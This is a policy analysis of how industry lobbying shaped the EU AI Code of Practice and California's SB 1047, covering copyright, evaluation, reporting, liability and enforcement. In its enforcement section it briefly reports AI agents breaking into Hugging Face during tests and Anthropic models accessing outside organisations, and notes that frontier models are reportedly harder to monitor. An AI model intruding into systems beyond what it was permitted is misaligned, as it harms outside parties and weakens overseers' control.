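The drafters kept outside evaluation in the final Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment, under which signatories ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to the company's own staff. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or be under its control. The commitment doesn't require an outside audit of the company's whole risk assessment, so it may be closer to the "independent testing" that the unsigned paper preferred.

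A provider can do without outside evaluators in two cases, though it must justify the omission to the AI Office in both. The first is when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, which addresses the worry about bottlenecks. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, within a small margin, and must not raise any materially different danger. A company's most capable new model would normally fail these conditions, so this exception mostly helps with less capable models. It is generous in that the earlier model may be one that was already on sale when the Code came out, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment.

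### Copyright checks on training data

Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it affected the data collection that models depend on. A source at a non-profit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

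Model providers objected mainly to two measures in the early drafts. These would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, and to ensure that they had lawful access to protected content. Google and Microsoft argued that this would "reverse the burden of proof". Developers would have to show that their data did not infringe copyright, although normally an author who alleges infringement has to prove it. The unsigned paper suggested requiring only "reasonable efforts" instead.

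The third draft of the Code replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them, and replaced a ban on infringing uses of the model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The third draft had six copyright measures and the final Code has five, according to a European Parliament briefing by EPRS (2025). The final Code dropped the measure on third-party datasets.

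The other duties survived in some form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must collect only lawfully accessible data when they crawl the web, respect machine-readable signals that a site's owner doesn't want its content used, avoid sites flagged for infringement, use technical safeguards against infringing output, and give rights holders somewhere to complain. These duties mainly concern a company's own web crawlers, and a developer that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books isn't crawling the web. The campaign group Open Future had pointed out this gap in the third draft, and dropping the check on third-party datasets did not narrow it. Copyright law still applies to such a developer, but the Code gives rights holders little help in finding out what happened.

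The burden-of-proof argument accurately describes ordinary copyright law, but authors usually can't tell whether a developer has used their work. Nina George of the European Writers' Council pointed out that without a list of titles, writers can't file complaints or check whether companies respect their refusals. Fortune (2025) reported that rights holders also objected to the third draft because it no longer required companies to disclose how they handle requests not to scrape content.

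The final text made one copyright measure stricter. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that the third draft exempted open-source developers from having to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. They must now at least warn users in the model's documentation.

The unsigned paper also opposed the Commission's template for the summary of training content that the Act requires, on the grounds that it threatened trade secrets. Companies have been slow to comply. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described leading developers' disclosures as vague.

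### Reports to the regulator and to the public

None of the quoted lobby papers opposes the safety chapter's central commitment to write a safety framework and follow it. Several of the providers already had such documents. The framework must explain how the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will add as a model becomes more dangerous, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. The provider must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the AI Office.

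The unsigned paper objected instead to the amount of reporting. It said that reporting precise parameter counts and details of computing infrastructure would create security risks, that reports every six months would take essential staff away from their work, and that the draft's performance indicators set "perverse incentives". The chairs removed the indicators from the third draft and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments in exchange.

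The Code kept six-monthly reporting, mostly as a duty to the regulator. A provider must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

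The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers describes this as a requirement to publish, but a company could argue that publication isn't necessary in its case. American companies attacked the Code as excessive, but on this point it is weaker than the law in their home state. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

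The Code's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than those in the American state laws. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15. Unlike the state laws, the Code requires signatories to report the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

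The changes between drafts fit the campaigners' claim that companies weakened the Code, especially on discrimination and copyright. They don't show that the lobby papers alone were responsible, because the chairs were also weighing hundreds of other submissions and had to stay within the Act. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted, since the final text includes expensive commitments to outside evaluation and detailed reports to the regulator.

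### Who signed, and why

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were still studying the text a day after its publication. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported 26 signatories by the start of August 2025. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not on it.

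| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed, with reservations | Hopes it will give Europeans access to good AI tools, but fears departures from copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Supports AI safety, but considers the copyright rules overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
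| Meta | Refused | The Code restricts innovation, creates legal uncertainty and exceeds the Act |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its choice in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The decision is revealing because the safety chapter is much the longest and most demanding of the three. xAI accepted outside evaluation, incident deadlines and reports to the regulator, and declined the chapters on documentation and copyright. It must still meet the Act's requirements on both, and has to show in some other way that it does.

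Meta refused to sign the Code, declaring that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", though refusing did not exempt it from the Act. Accounts differ on when it decided. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, before the third draft, and they take this as evidence that the content hardly mattered. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said only that the company would not sign without significant changes, which is more consistent with Meta still being undecided in July. By then, the final Code had moved towards industry's position on copyright and discrimination, so Meta's complaint about scope was weaker than it had been against the second draft.

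### The two-year pause and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They argued that companies faced unclear and overlapping rules and needed time to comply while the EU simplified them.

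The companies that asked for a pause had a point about timing, because the model duties would apply from 2 August and the Code that was supposed to explain them was already two months late. The Commission still refused, answering that a delay was "not going to happen at this time", as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act already delayed fines for model providers by one year. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for the pause.

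In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI, which has since become law, postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent.

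It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. The main change for model providers is in supervision. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* describes enforcement for general-purpose AI as centralised in the AI Office, which now also supervises AI systems that providers build on their own models, such as chatbots. A company like OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator instead of many national ones.

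In 2023, most of the industry wanted a law that regulated uses of AI. The outcome was almost the reverse, because by the end of 2026 the rules on models were in force while the main rules on high-risk uses were still a year away.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office will still begin with "technical compliance dialogues", the informal talks it held with providers over the previous year, and use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

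The AI Office used one of its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before EU authorities, called the earlier supervision "very cooperative" and found the new requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and mostly concerned safety and copyright. They are a preliminary step and may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

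Security incidents had made the questions more urgent. In July, during a security test, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. EU officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before the news became public.

It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Code is clearer, which is a practical advantage of having the companies' signatures. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the chapter includes development before release.

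Large developers have said little in public about enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had not answered Euractiv's questions about the August requests when it published its story, according to Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. Some have been more forthcoming with officials. KFGO reported that in May, before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity tools, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

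In September, leading developers including Google DeepMind and Anthropic were asking for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. In 2023, by contrast, companies wanted no special rules for the most capable models. The chairs described the Code as a possible bridge to formal European standards, so companies that lead the work on those standards might regain some of what they conceded in the Code.

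Small firms again wanted tougher treatment of the large developers, and sooner. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. It had 145 employees in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

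In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The same month, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety group CeSIA urged EU leaders to follow information requests with evaluations and then, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

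## Why did trade associations oppose California's SB 1047?

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Trade associations opposed the bill for much the same reason they had opposed rules for AI models in Brussels. They wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI and hold the people who misuse it responsible. They also had specific complaints about the text, and some of these were accurate about the bill as it stood in March 2024.

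### What the bill required in March 2024

The 20 March version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and other models that performed about as well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the bill's duties.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant "reasonably exclud[ing] the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause a disaster that would be much harder to bring about without the model. The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

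A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. One that couldn't could still train the model, but first had to protect it against theft, make a full shutdown possible and write a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model, add safeguards before release and certify its compliance every year. It could not train or release a model while there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

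The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have received the certifications, issued safety guidance and advised the attorney general on violations.

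CalChamber (2024) wrote to the committee on 26 March on behalf of eight associations, including TechNet, SIIA and CCIA. They registered their position as "oppose" rather than "oppose unless amended". Over the following months, Wiener and the bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups led by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered most of the associations' objections.

### Proving a model safe before training it

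The coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". As the coalition read the bill, developers had to show that a model was safe before they started training it, but they can't test a model until they have trained it.

The bill required a developer only to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". Committee staff pointed out that the answer could be no, and they expected most developers to give that answer and then train their models under the bill's safeguards. Under the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could also make a positive determination without testing anything if the new model would be less capable than an existing one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The bill therefore didn't stop anyone from training frontier models, and the coalition's objection, as worded, was wrong.

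The coalition could have made a stronger case against the bill's separate ban on training a model while an unreasonable risk remained, which also required a judgement about a model that didn't exist yet. The coalition didn't mention that ban in its letter.

A milder form of the objection succeeded. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the pre-training assessment confusing, quoted CalChamber's complaint about it and removed it from the bill. The committee also reasoned that a bill based on the riskiness of very large models shouldn't exempt some of them. Removing the assessment made the bill stricter in one respect, because it had been developers' only way out of the other duties. A late version of the bill still required a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training, but a developer can prepare both without knowing exactly what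 the model will be able to do.

The coalition also warned that developers could face criminal liability for certifying something that nobody could be sure of. In a July 2024 letter to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, published on the supporters' website SafeSecureAI (2024), Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees, because a perjury conviction in California requires a wilful statement that the speaker knew was false. The risk to an honest developer was therefore small, though some critics still feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the clause. Legislators replaced the criminal liability with civil liability in August.

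### Changes made by other people

The bill counted a dangerous ability "even if the hazardous capability would not manifest but for fine tuning" (training a finished model further on new data) and other changes by outside experts trying to demonstrate it. The coalition objected that this made developers responsible for what happened after someone else removed a model's protections.

The clause describes a reasonable test, since attackers would try the same changes. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable measures to stop others from turning their model into a harmful one. Every modified copy was a "derivative model", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it no matter how much others had changed or retrained it. Brookings, which rejects many of the opponents' claims, counts this among the bill's real problems.

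Legislators then set a high limit on the original developer's responsibility. Under the June text, responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a new model covered. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of a model fine-tuned below that threshold. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI, its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples of fine-tuning, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original training data.

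Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. He wrote that SB 1047 only let the attorney general sue as well, if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. He was right about existing law but understated the bill's scope. Until the August amendments, as Brookings notes, the attorney general could also sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

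The coalition wanted liability to "rest with the user who intended to do harm". That works for ordinary misuse, where a court can make the wrongdoer pay, but it does little about a biological attack, because no attacker could compensate thousands of victims and a lawsuit would deter few. The coalition's objection to developer liability was sound when strangers had extensively retrained a model, but much weaker for simple changes that the developer could foresee and test for.

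### Shutdown and open models

The coalition said that the shutdown duty would make it hard for developers to release open models, and it was right about the original wording. As introduced in February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The April text kept those words. "A person" could be anyone who had downloaded the model, and developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

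Wiener said he had never intended to cover copies outside the developer's control, and in June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition. Brookings found the new wording still ambiguous, because it required developer control for "derivatives" but not for the covered model itself. Amendments in August resolved the ambiguity. Brookings also says the earlier versions had clearly required developer control, which is hard to reconcile with the February and April definitions.

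The coalition thought incident reporting would force developers of open models to monitor every use of their models. This was wrong, because the 72-hour reporting deadline started running only when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it good reason to suspect one. However, the bill counted "unsafe behavior" by a model as an incident without defining "unsafe". The June text covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

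Even if the shutdown problem were solved, developers of open models couldn't recall a model or repair its safeguards after release. Brookings reports that a determined person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If tests showed that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a jury might well decide that publishing it was careless.

For this reason, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from another group of opponents, called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. It added that safety researchers depend on models they can examine for themselves. Open-source models would be phased out only if frontier models turned out to be dangerous, since a developer could still publish a model that had passed its tests. But research would suffer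 if developers kept models closed out of caution.

### The compute threshold

The March text of SB 1047 covered models with "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. The coalition objected that nobody could tell which models these were and that the thresholds "will become obsolete within a year".

Committee staff accepted the first complaint and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. But the performance test was meant to address the second complaint by covering powerful models that needed less computing power. Legislators dropped the test and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In August the coalition complained that the bill "continues to fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability", although in March it had criticized the performance test, which measured capability.

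The prediction about obsolescence was wrong, or at least early, since the three later state laws all use 10^26.

The coalition was right that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. Wiener replied that the threshold decided only which models needed testing. General performance rises fairly predictably with computing power, and the largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations, so nobody knew what a model trained with ten times as many could do. That is a good reason to start with the largest models. The danger from small models is a reason to cover more developers, but the coalition wasn't asking for that.

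### State or federal rules

The coalition wrote that "certain problems demand federal solutions". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also writing testing guidelines, which California's rules might contradict.

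The bill's drafters had tried to prevent this. They took their compute threshold from Biden's order and told developers to follow "applicable guidance" from NIST. But developers also had to follow guidance from the new state division and "industry best practices", which hardly existed yet. Committee staff thought the language was arguably too vague, so this part of the objection had merit. In *Setting the Record Straight*, SafeSecureAI later told members of Congress that the bill would not make NIST's testing guidance mandatory.

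Wiener defended state action in an August letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, also published by SafeSecureAI (2024). He wrote that Congress hadn't passed a major technology law in decades, apart from a measure against TikTok, and that a state that waited for complete standards would never legislate. He also rejected the warning that developers would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company couldn't escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

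The case for waiting depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The penalties

The March text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million without labour, the maximums were:

- first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
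- later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

The coalition called the bill's penalties "excessively harsh" and said, correctly, that they could reach "many millions". Whether they were too harsh depends on the comparison. A $10 million penalty is ten times the maximum that California later adopted in SB 53, but 2% of the $500 million in damage that SB 1047 used to define a disaster. A court could also order a developer to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

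The final version of the bill was milder because it based the maximum penalties only on computing costs, as the law firm Pillsbury (2024) notes. If computing made up $60 million of the $100 million, the maximums would fall to $6 million and $18 million. The final bill also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024).

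### How the coalition's letters changed

The coalition wrote again on 8 May, in a letter published by its member SIIA (2024). Before the final votes in August, it sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he vetoed it later that month.

| Objection | March | May | August | September |
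|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety determination before training | Yes | Yes | Acknowledged changes | No |
| Perjury | Yes | Yes | Acknowledged changes | Acknowledged changes |
| Size of penalties | Yes | Yes, plus punitive damages | No | No |
| Incident reports and the new state division | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Liability for other people's changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown and customer checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
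| Compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for federal rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost to the state budget | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm to start-ups and researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes |

By May legislators had replaced the positive safety determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the test was nearly the same. The Assembly committee abolished the exemption a month later, which suggests that the coalition's objection had merit. In May the coalition also objected that developers would have to send monthly updates indefinitely to employees who reported problems anonymously, and that the state would hold sensitive documents that the coalition thought safer with the companies.

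Over the summer, the coalition dropped some objections, mostly to provisions that legislators had removed or narrowed. On other points it kept criticising the bill as if nothing had changed. In September it still said that developers would have to give guarantees about what third parties might do with their models. By then the bill required reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied for centuries and that doesn't demand certainty. The coalition compared the bill to making an engine designer "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone else builds. The comparison fits cases where strangers heavily retrain a model, but a duty of reasonable care doesn't make liability automatic.

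It also claimed that "critical harms" included "automated phishing campaigns". Under the June text, a phishing campaign would have counted only if it was part of a cyberattack that hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

In its May letter, the coalition said the bill would cost California tens of millions of dollars, including spending on the new division and a public computing cluster. In its September letter, it used the same "tens of millions" to refer only to lost tax revenue. It showed no calculation in either letter.

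By August the coalition was telling legislators that no clarification could repair a bill that was "broken at its core". It objected most to "regulating the technology itself". No change to the perjury clause or the shutdown definition would have addressed that objection, so the coalition kept its position of "oppose" despite the concessions.

### Start-ups, investors and open-source developers

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate committee on 11 March, before the coalition did. It dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". Committee staff found this hard to reconcile with what industry leaders had said. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

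Its more original argument was that the bill could entrench the largest developers. A company that built on an existing model would avoid most of the duties, while one that trained a rival from scratch would face all of them, so companies might choose to build on the largest developers' models. The incentive was real but affected few companies, because a newcomer that stayed below the threshold had no duties either. The Assembly committee found a worse flaw in the same provision: a developer could copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee's amendments closed that loophole.

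NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital investors, wrote in August that compliance would burden small teams most. It reported that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That averages about $38 million each, and the typical company must have raised less, since a few very large ones pull up the average. Few of these start-ups could have spent $100 million on training one model, so the figures support Wiener's reply that the bill would affect almost no start-ups. The worry had been more reasonable in March, when the bill had no cost threshold and its performance test might eventually have covered cheaper models. NVCA's letter also quoted the "reasonably exclude" standard, which legislators had removed at least two months earlier.

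The better argument about start-ups was that the bill could reduce their access to other companies' models. Many start-ups can't afford to train a large model, so they build on open ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned that if developers stopped publishing their weights, start-ups would lose a way to compete with larger companies. It also called the bill premature and noted that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits. That figure shows that AI is useful to small businesses, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit depends on open frontier models.

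The AI Alliance also predicted, in its public statement supporting a veto, that the bill would make start-ups depend more on proprietary systems. It had earlier argued that companies have little control over a model after someone downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The Alliance's founders had a commercial interest in this argument, since the strategy of one of them, Meta, relied on giving its models away, but a duty that continues after a model's release does burden an open developer more than a closed one.

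### What the associations endorsed

The coalition did not oppose safety testing as such in any of its letters. It praised Biden's executive order and NIST's work on testing, and in August and September it pointed out that many members had signed the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated in 2023. Chamber of Progress liked the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

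The voluntary commitments overlapped heavily with the bill. Leading developers had promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Wiener said SB 1047 would turn these promises into law because companies might abandon them under new management or competitive pressure. The bill did this for testing and security, but the companies had not promised to build a shutdown capability, accept a state ban on releasing a dangerous model or pay penalties. The associations were therefore also opposing new duties.

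The coalition asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and told him it would "even support" an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on the safety standards that NIST's AI Safety Institute had just released. It didn't say whether it would accept penalties for developers that failed to meet those standards.

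## Where did AI developers differ from the trade associations on SB 1047?

By August 2024, the trade associations were telling legislators that no amendment could repair SB 1047. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already taken the position "support if amended" in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, promising to back the bill if legislators made every change it listed (Anthropic, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill outright.

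### Enforcement after a catastrophe

The July version of the bill required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", its term for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties for an inadequate one even if nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like, so a new state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic's own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

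Anthropic proposed that every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to train must publish a protocol, but could decide what to put in it. Under this proposal, before harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

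This last part clearly departed from the associations' position that the person who intended the harm should be liable. Anthropic compared a model with a laptop. A laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, so courts rightly don't blame it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so it has a duty to look for catastrophic misuses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. This comparison is more useful than the coalition's comparison with an engine designer because it ties responsibility to what the manufacturer can prevent.

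The weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that it relies heavily on deterrence. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting companies sceptical of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril", but the public would be at risk too. A developer, like an attacker, might also be unable to compensate thousands of victims, which would weaken the deterrent.

### What the August amendments changed

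Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's requests with his list and with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request | Result | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Partly adopted | Limited civil penalties to harm or imminent risk, but still allowed earlier court orders |
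| Consider the protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted | Made it one of the factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Partly adopted | Abolished the division, but gave the agency power over guidance and auditors |
| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing | Adopted | Dropped it |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Refused | Kept them |
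| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused | Also protected reports of unreasonable risk |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly adopted | Let contractors use the developer's reporting system |
| Remove criminal penalties | Adopted | Removed the perjury clause |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep the full one | Adopted | Required this, and let the attorney general see the full version |
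| Ask for less exact test plans before training | Partly adopted | Required a record of specific tests before release instead |
| Make clear that outsiders may test an untested model | Adopted | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" |
| Exclude military uses and drop the catch-all category of harm | Refused | Did neither |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Used $10 million, plus a compute threshold |
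| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused | Kept 72 hours |

Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". That is fair if all of Anthropic's requests count equally, since legislators adopted five, partly adopted six and refused four. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a blogger who supported the bill weighted the requests by importance and concluded that Anthropic got at least 75% of what it wanted. That estimate better reflects the outcome on Anthropic's main concerns, enforcement and the new agency.

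The amendments limited penalties more than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic had accepted enforcement against a developer that lied about its protocol, whether or not anyone was hurt. If no one was hurt, the amended bill allowed a civil penalty only if the lie created an imminent risk, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an order.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for these changes. In July, Wiener had told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the division, and Calvin credits both start-ups and larger companies with getting the pricing rule removed.

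On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It also thought the bill was needed because some developers had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

Its main remaining worry was that the state could bring back prescribed standards through the audits. The agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". If the agency wrote those rules badly, audits might no longer focus on safety.

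The Los Angeles Times listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but the company's Jack Clark said its letter to Newsom "isn't an endorsement". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That description fits the July version of SB 1047 better than the final one, which left the details of the protocol to each company, as Anthropic had told Newsom.

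### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill. OpenAI considered the risk of AI models helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It argued that states would compete with those agencies for the few available specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country against China.

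The point about specialists is a good one, and Anthropic agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory. But it doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress has not yet acted.

OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. One would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to computing for research, and the third would fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would require developers to test models or write safety protocols, so they were no substitute for SB 1047.

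According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials overseeing the protocols, but not to anything the protocols had to contain.

OpenAI saw a role for states on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It supported another California bill that summer, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. This support is consistent with its letter, but it weakens the warning about a patchwork of state rules, because a company operating nationwide would also have to follow differing rules on labels.

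### Meta's open models, Google and Microsoft

Meta objected to the duties themselves. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Anthropic had noticed the same lack of standards but concluded that the law should require a protocol and let developers choose its contents.

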